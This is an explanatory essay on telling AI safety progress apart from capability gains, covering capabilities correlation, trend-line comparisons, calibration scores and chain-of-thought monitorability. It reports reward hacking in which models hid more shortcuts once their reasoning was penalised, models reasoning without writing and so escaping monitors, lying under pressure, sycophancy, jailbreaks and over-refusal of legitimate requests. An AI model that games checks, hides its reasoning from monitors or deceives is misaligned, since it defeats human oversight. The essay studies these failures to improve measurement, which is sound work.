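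The MT-Bench benchmark uses a language model to grade answers in 80 conversations by criteria meant to match human preferences. Ren and colleagues found that some of the best base models scored higher on it than many chat models, so a strong enough base model could make up for the lack of fine-tuning.

Raters' preferences also cover more than competence. Raters can mark down an answer that helps with a crime, and preference training can then make a model safer. But they may also reward flattery. Ren and colleagues found that more capable chat models were more sycophantic, meaning they more often repeated back the answer the user preferred. Preference training can't be the whole explanation, because base models showed nearly the same trend.

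To limit the side effect, Hendrycks and Mazeika propose teaching models about lasting human values, such as knowledge and friendship, instead of preferences about tasks. This may help, but it doesn't remove the problem, because recognising that an action is wrong takes understanding. Ren and colleagues found that scores on a test of everyday moral knowledge closely followed general capability, and a model that can identify cruelty won't necessarily avoid it.

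### Capability can make a model more dangerous

A model that learns chemistry learns which mixtures give off poisonous gas, which is useful to both a factory's safety officer and a poisoner. Ren and colleagues used a benchmark of questions on biology, chemistry and computer security as a proxy for knowledge useful in making weapons or carrying out cyberattacks. More capable models generally answered more questions correctly in all three fields. On this measure, ordinary progress makes models more dangerous unless developers suppress the knowledge or stop people from using it.

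Progress can also weaken a safeguard. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. If an agent is going to delete records to hide a mistake, the plan may appear there first, and a second model that reads the text can raise an alarm. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, calls the relevant property monitorability. Its *Technical primer* (2026) defines this as how well people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

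Reading a model's reasoning to monitor it works best when the model has to write in order to think. People need paper for long division but not for 7 × 8, and as models improve, they can do more without writing. AISI measured this with mathematics problems, rating each by the time a strong contest student would need. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra solved problems rated at about 40 minutes without writing any working. Earlier models had reached about 6 minutes. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make systems monitorable are weakening.

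In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Jeffrey Wang and colleagues found that unwritten reasoning improves when a base model has lower perplexity, meaning it predicts text better. Some changes to a model's architecture also improve it. Better text prediction is the central aim of pretraining, so developers can hardly avoid this effect by giving up some minor feature. The team describes unwritten reasoning as an imperfect proxy for monitorability, but expects models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent. The forum post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence of the link and recommends that every leading laboratory publish its own figures.

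Astra stayed within its limits in OpenAI's test but also made a large jump in unwritten reasoning. Mills (2026) writes in *AI models are becoming unknowable* that models may be getting safer while also getting harder to monitor. A single safety score would hide this conflict.

The link between capability and monitoring need not always hold, however. A model could also defeat a monitor by controlling what it writes. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* (March 2026) tested whether 13 models could follow rules in their written reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. None complied more than 15.4% of the time. Larger models did somewhat better, but models did worse when they reasoned for longer, and one small model's success rate fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues reported in November that reinforcement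 learning can also increase this control, so the effect probably depends on how developers do the training.

Developers may also be able to restore some of the monitorability that training has reduced. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its written reasoning is informative about its final output. Monitorability improved in all three models tested, whose reasoning earlier training had made harder to monitor. This kind of method could produce differential safety progress if it keeps working as models learn to do more reasoning without writing it down.

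### Attempts to draw the line in words

Many researchers have tried to define safety separately from capability. One proposal contrasts capability, or what an AI system can do, with aimability, or how readily people can direct it towards a chosen goal. The best argument for this distinction is that greater capability can make an omission in an instruction more harmful. Suppose a hospital tells a powerful system to cut costs and doesn't mention waiting times. If longer waits save money, nothing in the instruction limits how much the system lengthens them, and a more powerful system will find more extreme ways to save.

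The best reply is that directing a system depends partly on how well it can work out what people want. A more capable system may infer that the hospital doesn't want patients to wait for a year. And if aiming a system means getting it to satisfy people's preferences in general, it requires building a system that can do almost anything. Ren and colleagues found that the usual alignment benchmarks behave much like other capability benchmarks, and call many of the distinctions drawn in this debate "distinctions without a difference". That is a fair criticism of the benchmarks, but it doesn't show that aimability is the same as capability, since a better test might still distinguish them.

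Other researchers separate a system's goals from its skills. Suppose a delivery robot trains in buildings where the reception desk is always by the front door. It may learn to go to the front door rather than the desk. If so, it will still go to the front door in a new building where the desk is upstairs, and better navigation would get it there faster without correcting its goal. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, because the robot's skills carry over to the new setting but the intended goal does not.

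This distinction is useful for describing failures, but it is hard to apply by observing behaviour alone. The robot may have the wrong goal, or it may have the right goal but be unable to recognise a desk in an unfamiliar place. The second is a fault of skill, which more training in recognising desks would fix. Ren and colleagues add that if goal failures do persist as models become more capable, current alignment benchmarks must be failing to capture them, because scores on those benchmarks rise with capability.

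A third proposal separates worst-case performance from average performance. Ren and colleagues give the example that someone who becomes more resistant to toxins doesn't become noticeably more intelligent. Similarly, a program that withstands a fuzzer's odd inputs is not generally faster or easier to use. However, handling difficult cases is part of being competent. A self-driving car that handles rare situations well drives better, and one might expect a superintelligent system not to misidentify a picture when a few pixels are altered.

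### How well verbal arguments predict measurements

Ren and colleagues think such arguments are a poor guide. Their clearest example is the argument that worst-case performance is separate from general capability. Scores on ANLI, a set of reading puzzles that people wrote to fool the best language models of the time, closely follow general capability. But the argument holds for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model break its rules, because resistance to them did not rise with capability. Similarly, in image recognition, success on naturally confusing photographs followed ordinary accuracy, while resistance to small, deliberate alterations did not.

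Two explanations that could repair the argument after the fact sound as reasonable as the original, but neither fully fits the evidence. Ren and colleagues suggest that fixed sets of hard examples may be more prone to measure capability than attacks that adapt to the model. But researchers had developed the jailbreak prompts in their study against other models and reused them, so this explanation doesn't fit neatly. Another possible explanation is that ANLI rewards correct answers, whereas a model can pass a jailbreak test by refusing, which takes no knowledge. That accounts for the language results, but the test with altered pictures also rewards correct answers, and its scores did not follow accuracy.

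Ren and colleagues conclude from cases like these that alignment theory, the practice of reasoning from large future risks down to research problems, is "a counterproductive paradigm for guiding ML safety research". They object mainly to chains of several deductions about how machine-learning systems will behave. They accept that speculation can help people spot possible failures early, such as a system that resists correction.

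Defenders of conceptual work have good answers to the broader verdict against it. Hendrycks wrote the arguments both for and against each research area, mostly in a few sentences each, and a supporter might have made a stronger case. Ren and colleagues also rely on verbal reasoning when it suits them. They skip the debate about weapons knowledge because a benchmark that rewards ignorance "obviously" runs against capability, and their measurements confirm this. They also propose distinguishing between knowing what is ethical and tending to act on it, though they warn readers not to rely on this distinction without testing it.

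Later evidence also supported some of the earlier conceptual predictions. In 2022 Hendrycks and Mazeika argued that people's preferences favour smarter models and that truthfulness includes ordinary accuracy. Two years later, Ren and colleagues found that scores on standard tests of both closely tracked general capability. The predictions may have held up because the arguments for them had only one or two steps. Researchers also need concepts before they can measure anything. A low correlation with capability can't show that a test measures honesty, and without the distinction between honesty and accuracy, nobody would have known to look for a better test.

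Research on monitoring is another example. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) warned that the chance to read models' reasoning might be fragile. In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) described how AI systems might become harder to oversee, drawing on 25 expert interviews, published research and internal analysis. That December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues) reported test results showing that many of the properties behind monitorability were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". The forecast, which was based partly on existing evidence, was right about the direction but wrong about some of the speed. The researchers could discover this because they had published the forecast before the results came in. Anyone who proposes a new way to separate safety from capability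 can do the same by stating, before testing, which scores should rise with general capability and which should not.

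## Testing whether a method improves safety by more than capability

In their 2022 paper, Hendrycks and Mazeika ask researchers to measure how much a new safety method improves a safety score and how much it changes general capabilities, then check whether safety rose by more than ordinary progress would have raised it. The paper spells out only these steps, and most of the remaining detail comes from its examples and a questionnaire at the end.

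Suppose a hospital uses a program that sorts chest X-rays into twenty known diseases. When a patient has some other disease, the program confidently names one of the twenty. A researcher has a method to make the program notice unfamiliar scans, so that a doctor can look at them. The full test would go like this:

1. Name the hazard, which here is a confident wrong diagnosis for a patient whose disease the program has never seen.
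2. Choose a safety measure, such as how well the program tells unfamiliar scans from familiar ones.
3. Choose measures of general capability. The obvious one here is accuracy, the share of familiar diseases that the program names correctly. For other systems, Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, or scores in Atari video games.
4. Apply the method to a fixed model, so that nothing else differs between the program with the method and the program without it.
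5. Report the changes in both safety and capability, even if capability fell.
6. Compare the result with what ordinary progress would have brought.

Keeping the model fixed lets the researcher attribute any change to the method. In a co-written forum post on open safety problems, Hendrycks points out that most research on anomaly detection (spotting inputs unlike a model's training data) tries to extract better warning scores from a finished model. The model stays the same, so this work largely avoids capabilities externalities. If a method works during training instead, the researcher can train two copies on the same data with the same amount of compute and use the method on only one.

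Many calibration methods pass this part of the test automatically. Suppose a program that decides whether scans show pneumonia is 95% sure of each answer on one batch, but only 80% of the answers are right. The program computes its confidence from the logarithm of the odds, which is 2.94 at 95% and 1.39 at 80%. Dividing this score by 2.12 lowers the stated confidence on the batch to 80%. The division never changes which diagnosis the program rates as more likely, so its diagnoses stay the same and its accuracy stays at 80%.

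### Three models and a trend line

Hendrycks and Mazeika explain the comparison with a diagram that plots a safety score against general capabilities. Compared with the starting point, model A, model B has a better safety score and the same capabilities, while model C is both safer and more capable. They consider B the clearer improvement because added capability can either help or harm safety. They say C does not improve the balance between safety and capabilities.

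The positions of A and C alone can't justify that verdict, because C might have gained more safety than its extra capability would normally bring. To find out, a researcher needs data on ordinary models. The paper provides this for anomaly detection by plotting image-recognition models by their accuracy on ImageNet and by how well they detect anomalies. AUROC, a common measure of detection, is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen anomaly a higher warning score than a randomly chosen ordinary picture. Guessing gives 50% and perfect detection gives 100%.

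More accurate models tended to be better detectors, so the points follow a rising trend. The plot shows a method that improves capability and moves a model along the trend, leaving it no safer than it would be by default. Other methods can improve detection without a substantial gain in accuracy, which moves a model above the trend. Hendrycks says that if the trend continued, even 100% accuracy would come nowhere near solving anomaly detection. Some techniques for raising accuracy, such as training a model on blends of two pictures (mixup), even make detection worse.

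The hospital's program can show how the comparison works. All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that ordinary X-ray programs follow the rule

safety = 40 + 0.5 × accuracy,

where safety is the AUROC in per cent. The hospital's program has an accuracy of 76 and a safety score of 78, which puts it exactly on the line. One team shows it X-rays of hands and knees during training and teaches it to give them high warning scores. Its accuracy stays at 76 and its safety score rises to 86. Another team trains the original program on many more chest scans, which raises its accuracy to 84 and its safety score to 82.

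Both teams can truthfully report a better safety score. But an ordinary program with an accuracy of 84 would have a safety score of 40 + 0.5 × 84 = 82, so the extra chest scans only moved the program along the line. The hand and knee X-rays raised the program's safety score 8 points above the line, so only that team made differential safety progress.

The hand and knee method resembles Outlier Exposure, a real method that Hendrycks and Mazeika use as an example. Its developers found that showing anomaly detectors a wide variety of real-world outliers made them much better at detecting kinds they had never seen. Ren and colleagues also cite methods that made models much more robust without necessarily making them more capable.

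*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a synthesis of research on how AI agents fail, similarly reports that safety fine-tuning reduced agents' vulnerability by substantially more than growth in general capability would predict. The weaknesses it covers include obeying malicious instructions planted in material the agent reads. A synthesis of separate studies is weaker evidence than one test on a fixed model, but this one does compare the safety gain with the gain expected from general progress.

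### Ratio, difference or distance from the trend

Hendrycks and Mazeika describe the goal as improving the balance between safety and capabilities or, "so to speak", a safety-capabilities ratio. They were right to use "ratio" loosely, because dividing one score by the other can mislead. The table adds a smaller ordinary program to the hospital example and compares three ways to combine the scores.

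| Program | Accuracy | Safety | Safety ÷ accuracy | Safety gain minus accuracy gain | Distance above trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76 | 78 | 1.03 | 0 | 0 |
| Trained with hands and knees | 76 | 86 | 1.13 | 8 | 8 |
| Trained on more chest scans | 84 | 82 | 0.98 | −4 | 0 |
| Smaller ordinary program | 60 | 70 | 1.17 | 8 | 0 |

The smaller program has the best ratio, even though it is worse than the original at both jobs and nobody has used a safety method on it. On this trend line, any loss of accuracy improves the ratio. The ratio also depends on where the safety scale begins. Guessing gives an AUROC of 50, so a researcher could reasonably subtract 50 from every safety score to make guessing count as zero. The extra chest scans lowered the ratio from 1.03 to 0.98 on the original scale, but on the new scale they would raise it from 0.37 to 0.38, so the same training would count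 as a success instead of a failure.

Subtracting the accuracy gain from the safety gain is no better, because it treats one point of accuracy as equal to one point of safety. That is why the smaller program ties with the one that learned from hands and knees. If each point of accuracy normally brought 1.5 points of safety, every ordinary improvement would look like a safety advance.

Distance from the trend avoids these problems because the data determine the exchange rate. When a method changes a single model, the calculation is

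gain beyond the trend = change in safety − slope × change in capability.

The extra chest scans produce 4 − 0.5 × 8 = 0, and the hand and knee X-rays produce 8 − 0.5 × 0 = 8. This measure best fits the definition of differential safety progress, but it needs scores from enough ordinary models to draw a reliable line. If such models often miss the line by 5 points, a single new model 8 points above it could be there by chance. If the same model scores 8 points higher with the method than without it, that is stronger evidence, because the model's quirks affect both scores.

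The trend line also moves as methods spread. If every hospital supplier adopted the hand and knee method, new programs would be about 8 points safer at each level of accuracy, and the method would be ordinary practice. A claim of differential progress therefore needs a date and a list of the models used to fit the line.

The size of a gain in percentage points can't show how much the gain is worth. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend thinking about reliability in "nines", where 90% success is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. Each additional nine cuts failures tenfold, even though the move from 99% to 99.9% is less than one percentage point. Suppose one method raises the share of requests a model handles safely from 78% to 86%, and another raises a better model's share from 90% to 96%, with capabilities unchanged in both cases. The first method gains more points but removes only about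 a third of the failures, while the second removes three fifths. When failures matter more than points, the researcher should report both the gain in points and the share of failures removed.

### Methods that make a system less useful

A method can also score above the trend by making a system less capable. Suppose a change to the hospital's program raises its safety score from 78 to 83 but lowers its accuracy from 76 to 66. The gain beyond the trend is 5 − 0.5 × (−10) = 10, which is larger than the gain from the hand and knee X-rays, although the safety score rose by less. In the extreme case, switching the program off would prevent all its confident wrong diagnoses.

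Hendrycks and Mazeika count adversarial training as improving the balance between safety and capability, even though it reduces accuracy. In adversarial training, developers train an image model on pictures with small alterations designed to fool it. The model becomes harder to fool, but it makes more mistakes on unaltered pictures and training costs considerably more. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that vulnerability to such alterations is a security problem companies cannot simply ignore, and they hope companies will find the protection worth these drawbacks. They acknowledge that, because of the drawbacks, most image classifiers in use are trained without it.

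Adversarial training meets the definition of differential safety progress, but it protects people only if someone uses it. Funders should ask separately how much accuracy a method loses, how much money it takes and how inconvenient it is, because they can't see these drawbacks in a single number. Reducing them in an existing protection can be as valuable as creating a new one. Hendrycks and Mazeika similarly say that future developers will weigh drawbacks against benefits when deciding which safety features to include.

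### Whether safety research should avoid capability gains

A method can improve the balance even if it also raises capability. If a method raised the hospital program's accuracy to 84 and its safety score to 90, it would land 8 points above the line, just as the hand and knee method did. Hendrycks and Mazeika advise safety researchers to be more cautious and aim for no capabilities externalities, so that their work more clearly benefits safety. They would prefer safety researchers to work with capability researchers rather than treat them as opponents, with each group concentrating on its own goal, as security engineers and other software engineers do.

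Some researchers say they need more capable models, such as ones that reason better, to study long-term safety problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that plenty of neglected safety problems don't require this, and that safety researchers can wait for others to advance capabilities and then use the results. This is a good reason not to set out to improve capabilities, but a weaker reason to reject a safety method that improves them slightly as a side effect. If others will soon make the same advance anyway, the side effect changes little. How soon they would make it depends on what happens after publication.

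Other researchers say that a team with good motives must build powerful AI before its competitors do. Hendrycks and Mazeika doubt that any team could reliably keep a large lead. They add that even if one could, putting more resources into safety research might reduce risk more.

The remaining objection is that safety work creates a false sense of security and so leads companies to release systems earlier. In 2022 Hendrycks and Mazeika answered that many companies clearly lacked credible safety efforts, citing Google Brain, which had no safety research team. They said the field would need to guard against false confidence in future. But in October 2026 Google published a safety and security report of more than 90 pages on a single model, Gemini 4 Argon. Companies can now cite far more safety work when they defend a release, so the objection deserves more weight now.

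The strict advice to avoid any capability gain is most useful when a researcher is choosing between two methods that improve safety equally. It would be a poor general rule, since it would rule out a method that made a model much safer and slightly more capable.

### Side effects that the scores miss

A method that leaves a model's capabilities unchanged can still help other people build more capable models. Hendrycks and Mazeika therefore ask both whether a method increased general capabilities in the experiment and whether anyone could use it to do so. Their X-Risk Sheet is a questionnaire for researchers to include with a paper. Researchers use it to explain how their work improves safety more than capabilities, and to describe a way the work might speed up capabilities or increase the risk of a catastrophe.

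One completed sheet covers Jiminy Cricket, a set of 25 text adventure games that researchers use to test whether an AI agent can avoid immoral actions. Its makers labelled the morality of the actions available to players. To run their experiments in a reasonable time, they also modified a widely used software library so that it generated text from the language model GPT-2 more efficiently. The sheet lists this as a contribution to general capabilities research, but a small one because other tools already offered similar speedups. Comparing the agents' safety and game scores would not have revealed this contribution.

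The people who fill in the sheet have an interest in the result. *The Expertise Problem* (2022), a study of preference training, includes a sheet in which the researchers explain how the work improves safety more than capabilities. They answered that they hoped to make preference training more capable, which would improve performance on tasks that are hard to specify, such as alignment research. This answer describes a gain in capability and a hope about how people will use it, but does not compare the two. The researchers also acknowledged that the work might make agents more helpful and better at research and decision-making. A reviewer can learn a lot from such admissions, but the sheet does not prove that the balance has improved.

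### When the model changes along with the method

The comparison fails if researchers change the model and the method at the same time. Suppose a contest ranks road-sign programs by their accuracy in fog. One team adds a new safety method to a standard program and raises its score from 50 to 56. Another team adds a different method to a much larger program and reaches 65. The second team wins, but its program might have scored 64 without any safety method. The ranking is useful to someone buying a program, but a funder can't tell from it which method helped more. Ren and colleagues name research on coping with changed conditions, like the fog here, as an example of safety work that may not be distinct enough from capability.

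Results on one kind of model may not hold for another. Adversarial training lowers the ordinary accuracy of image models, but Hendrycks and Mazeika mention research in which it improved the overall performance of language models. Hendrycks also finds that difficult examples written by people seem to make language models generally more capable, while automated attacks do so much less. A robustness method that improves safety by more than capability in image models therefore needs to be tested again on language models.

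Companies often fine-tune a chat model for a particular job, and this can weaken its refusal to help with harmful requests even when the training examples are harmless. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) compares the original tests of two highly cited methods for preventing this, SaLoRA and SafeLoRA. The tests differed in which parts of the models were fine-tuned, the fine-tuning settings, the harmful questions and the programs used to judge the answers, so nobody can tell from them which method protects better.

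Vishnubhotla and colleagues propose choosing the settings by how well the model learns its intended job, as a company would. They fine-tuned four small chat models on tasks such as school mathematics and science questions, and tested them after each of five passes through the training examples. Safety generally got worse in the first two passes and then improved. The two largest models ended about as safe as they had begun. The final versions were usually the most accurate, so a company would probably have chosen them. A study that stopped after one pass would have reported damage that the company's users might never have encountered.

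### When the safety score is wrong

Testers often measure safety by asking a model for help with something harmful and counting how often it refuses. A program that replied "I can't help with that" to every message would get a perfect score. A mathematics test would expose that program, but it wouldn't expose a model that refuses only when a request sounds dangerous. Such a model could solve every equation and still refuse to tell a nurse which dose of a medicine is fatal. It would lie above the trend line, because its safety score would be high and its capability score unchanged. XSTest, one of the sources of questions that Vishnubhotla and colleagues used, contains 200 unsafe requests and 250 safe ones that resemble unsafe requests, so testers can also count unnecessary refusals.

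A model can also give a safe answer without refusing, for example by explaining the dangers and suggesting where to get help. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared a judge that scored compliance with one that scored harmful content, the scores did not agree well. The choice of judge could change the conclusion about whether fine-tuning had made a model less safe.

Their study also found the opposite error. After fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions, some models replied to harmful requests with a single letter. The automated judge rated many of these replies unsafe, although a single letter contains no harmful information. The models had lost the ability to answer coherently, and the ratings made this look like a lack of safety. Counting the replies as safe would be more accurate, but it would be wrong to credit the fine-tuning with a safety advance. Researchers therefore have good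 reason to report capability alongside safety, even when they expect capability to stay the same.

A safety score is least reliable when training has directly penalized what it measures. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes an example involving reward hacking, where a model earns a good grade by a shortcut instead of doing the task. A programming model might write the expected test answers straight into its code. In a small training run that was not part of any production model, a penalty for shortcuts also affected the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the main results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Words related to hacking became 61% less frequent, but features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

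If the 26% rise applies to shortcuts as a whole, for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end. The number of unmentioned shortcuts rose about fourfold, from 11 to 46, while the number mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. A researcher who measured safety by the frequency of hacking-related words, and found no change in capability, would have placed this model well above the trend line, even though it was taking more shortcuts and leaving more of them unmentioned.

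Google also looked at a comparable run in which grading no longer had access to the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the decline. A researcher testing a method that may change what a model writes in its reasoning should keep at least one measure of safety out of training. Here, they could check the finished code for shortcuts, whatever the model wrote about them.

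## Testing whether a safety benchmark measures more than capability

A researcher testing a method can apply it to one fixed model and see what changes, but buyers and regulators usually have to compare finished models that differ in size, training data and much else. When a new model gets a record score on a safety benchmark, they need to know whether any equally capable model would have scored about as well. To find out, Ren and colleagues proposed giving many models both the safety benchmark and a range of general capability tests, then calculating how closely the two rankings of the models agree. They call the result the capabilities correlation.

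### How to calculate a capabilities correlation

The method needs only a table of scores and standard statistical software:

1. Make a table with a row for each model and a column for each capability benchmark. Ren and colleagues used 12 benchmarks, including school mathematics, medical exam questions, logic puzzles and common-sense reasoning.
2. Standardise each column by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. Each column then has a mean of 0 and a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of 1, so no benchmark counts for more just because its scores vary more.
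3. Find the first principal component. This is a set of weights, one for each benchmark, that makes the models' weighted totals differ as much as possible. The squares of the weights must add up to 1.
4. Multiply each model's standardised scores by the weights and add them up. The total is the model's capabilities score. Software may return the weights with their signs reversed, in which case the researcher flips them so that better models score higher.
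5. Rank the models by capabilities score and again by safety score, with higher always meaning safer. The Spearman correlation measures how well the two rankings agree, from 100% for identical rankings to −100% for opposite ones.

If no models tie, the Spearman correlation is

1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) ÷ (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. The table works through an invented example with five models, two capability tests and two safety tests.

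| Model | Maths | Medicine | Maths, standardised | Medicine, standardised | Capabilities score | Truthfulness | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 45 | −1.41 | −0.95 | −1.67 | 50 | 60 |
| B | 30 | 40 | −0.71 | −1.26 | −1.39 | 45 | 65 |
| C | 40 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 50 |
| D | 50 | 75 | 0.71 | 0.95 | 1.17 | 80 | 55 |
| E | 60 | 80 | 1.41 | 1.26 | 1.89 | 70 | 70 |

With two benchmarks that rise together, both weights are 0.707, so model D's capabilities score is 0.707 × (0.71 + 0.95) = 1.17. The truthfulness ranking matches the capabilities ranking except that A and B swap places, as do D and E. Four models are each off by one rank, so the squared differences add up to 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 80%. On fairness, four models are each off by two ranks, so the squared differences add up to 16 and the correlation is 20%. In this example, a company could raise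 its truthfulness score just by building a more capable model, but that would probably do little for its fairness score.

Ren and colleagues applied the method separately to 27 base models and 26 chat models. The first principal component accounted for 78.3% of the variance in the base models' standardised scores on 12 capability benchmarks, and 70.8% in the chat models'. A single score therefore describes a chat model's general ability fairly well, though it misses almost 30% of the variation. An appendix mentions computing Spearman correlations between the benchmarks before finding the component, so the published code is the best guide to reproducing the exact figures.

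The capabilities score depends on which benchmarks the researchers chose. As a check, they also correlated each safety score with training compute, which they could find or estimate for 21 of the 26 chat models. For base models, the capabilities score had a 96.5% correlation with compute.

Ren and colleagues offer two comparisons for judging whether a correlation is high. The mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance tests that measure much the same skills, have a correlation of 81.5%. Pairs of capability benchmarks in their study had an average correlation of 67.5% for chat models. They treat anything below 40% as low and set no exact threshold for high. MATH, a set of competition problems, had a correlation of only 61.5% with the capabilities score for chat models, even though it was one of the 12 benchmarks used to compute that score. A safety benchmark with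 a correlation of around 60% is thus about as strongly correlated with general capability as a difficult mathematics test.

### Results for the models of 2023 and 2024

About half of the safety benchmarks closely followed general capability. The table gives a selection of results for chat models.

| Safety benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capabilities | Correlation with compute |
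|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers of the kind people prefer | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| GPQA | Answering graduate-level science questions | 77.7% | 77.2% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% | 34.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 28.5% | 2.8% |
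| Root-mean-square calibration error | Stating suitable confidence | 20.1% (with accuracy) | – |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to break the model's rules | −31.4% | −15.2% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% | −66.8% |
| Hazardous biology knowledge | Getting questions relevant to weapons wrong | −87.5% | −91.1% |

GPQA and the hazardous-knowledge test are near opposite ends of the table, although both consist of difficult science questions. GPQA, which is included because researchers use it to study scalable oversight, rewards correct answers, while the hazardous-knowledge test rewards incorrect ones. The way a test is scored is sometimes a better predictor of its correlation with capability than the safety problem it addresses.

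The negative correlation between capability and jailbreak resistance in chat models is low by the study's own standard, so more capable models were not reliably better or worse at resisting. Among base models, the correlation was −79.2%. Base models haven't been trained to refuse, so an incapable one may look safe mainly because it can't write a usable answer to a harmful request.

Two parts of the same benchmark can also correlate very differently with capability. BBQ tests for social bias with questions that come in two forms. An ambiguous question might mention a teenager and a pensioner in a phone shop and ask which of them needed help. The right answer is that nobody can tell, and a biased model picks the pensioner. The unambiguous form adds a sentence that gives the answer, so it mainly tests reading comprehension. The correlation with capability was −37.3% for the ambiguous form and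 76.8% for the unambiguous one. BBQ's creators had presented the unambiguous form as a comparison for the ambiguous one, but Ren and colleagues found that Google DeepMind had reported it as a safety result for its Gemma models.

Scoring rules also affect how closely a benchmark correlates with capability. In one version of TruthfulQA, models write their own answers, and "I have no comment" counts as truthful. For chat models, truthfulness alone had a correlation of only 32.8%, but this rose to 72.9% when answers also had to be informative. On RuLES, which tests whether models keep to simple rules, the correlation was 41.6% for basic rule-following but fell to 16.1% when a user tried to trick the model into breaking the rules.

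A high correlation makes a benchmark useful for safetywashing only if scores also rise by a noticeable amount. If every model scored between 70 and 71, and more capable models always scored slightly higher, the rank correlation would be 100%, but the difference would be too small for a company to advertise. Ren and colleagues therefore also look at the slope, which is how much the safety score rises as capability increases. ETHICS had a high slope, while MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventures that measures harmful and power-seeking behaviour, had a low one because its scores barely changed from model to model.

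### Two ways to score calibration

Calibration is the clearest case in which the formula alone decides whether a benchmark measures capability. Suppose two models answer yes-or-no questions. One is always 60% sure and is right 60% of the time, while the other is always 90% sure and is right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated. Yet the difference in accuracy changes the Brier score, where lower is better:

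- For the first model, it is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24.
- For the second, it is 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09.

The second model's score is much better only because it answers more questions correctly. The root-mean-square calibration error, the square root of the Brier score's calibration term, is zero for both models.

Real models show the same effect. Ren and colleagues found that calibration measured by the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy across chat models and 98.5% across image models. When they measured calibration by root-mean-square error instead, the correlations were 20.1% and 15.2%. A company that reported Brier scores for successive models could therefore announce steady progress on calibration without improving it.

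The better measure still correlated somewhat with accuracy. The chat models' correlation of 20.1% was on MMLU, a broad set of exam-style questions. It was 38.6% on medical questions and 47.9% on a test of everyday physical reasoning, which is above the study's own limit for a low correlation. After the researchers adjusted each model's confidence with a single number, as in the earlier pneumonia example, the correlation fell to 31.0% on the medical questions and −7.0% on the physical reasoning test. A benchmark's correlation can depend on the questions and on such adjustments, so a report should name both.

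### The same properties in newer models

The best models in the 2024 study, such as Mixtral 8x22B and Llama-3 70B, are now several generations old. Even then, the researchers found a clear gap between them and GPT-4o, the only closed model added for comparison. Some of the capability tests are also too easy to rank current models, since GPT-4o already scored 100% on one and 95.8% on another. The 2024 percentages therefore can't be applied to a new model without repeating the measurement. Later studies use other tests and sometimes other statistics, so their figures can't be compared directly with the earlier ones, but they show which patterns have lasted.

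Human preference still correlates with capability. In the 2024 study, Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous models' answers, had a correlation of 62.1% with the capabilities score. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) compares a broad capability index with rankings on the same site, now called LMArena. Across 69 models, the correlation was −0.70, which is negative only because better models have lower rank numbers. The capability index seems sound, since it had a correlation of 0.93 with a separate index from the research group Epoch AI across 504 models.

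#### Honesty apart from accuracy

TruthfulQA still mostly tests knowledge, so researchers have built other benchmarks that compare a model's answer with what the model itself treats as true. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) does this with 1,500 examples. For example, a tester might ask a model acting as a company's spokesperson to deny a product recall that happened. The tester also asks neutrally whether the recall happened, repeating the question three times and sometimes adding related questions. If the neutral answers agree, they count as the model's belief. The model has lied if its statement as spokesperson contradicts that belief, whether or not the belief is correct.

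Across 27 models, training compute had a Spearman correlation of 87.3% with accuracy and −59.9% with honesty. Grok 2 lied in 63% of cases and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 27%, but no model in the main comparison was openly honest in more than 46%, because models also evaded many questions. The automated scoring seems reasonably reliable. It agreed with human labels 86.4% of the time, and when the researchers removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether it had lied, its replies matched the scoring in 83.6% of cases.

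The negative correlation may exaggerate how much honesty declines with scale. The main score penalizes a model only for lying, and by this definition a model with no consistent belief can't lie. Smaller models gave inconsistent answers more often, so they had fewer chances to lose points. Calculating the lie rate only over cases where the model had a consistent belief would remove this advantage. Even so, the result is strong evidence that larger models had not become honest just by learning more facts.

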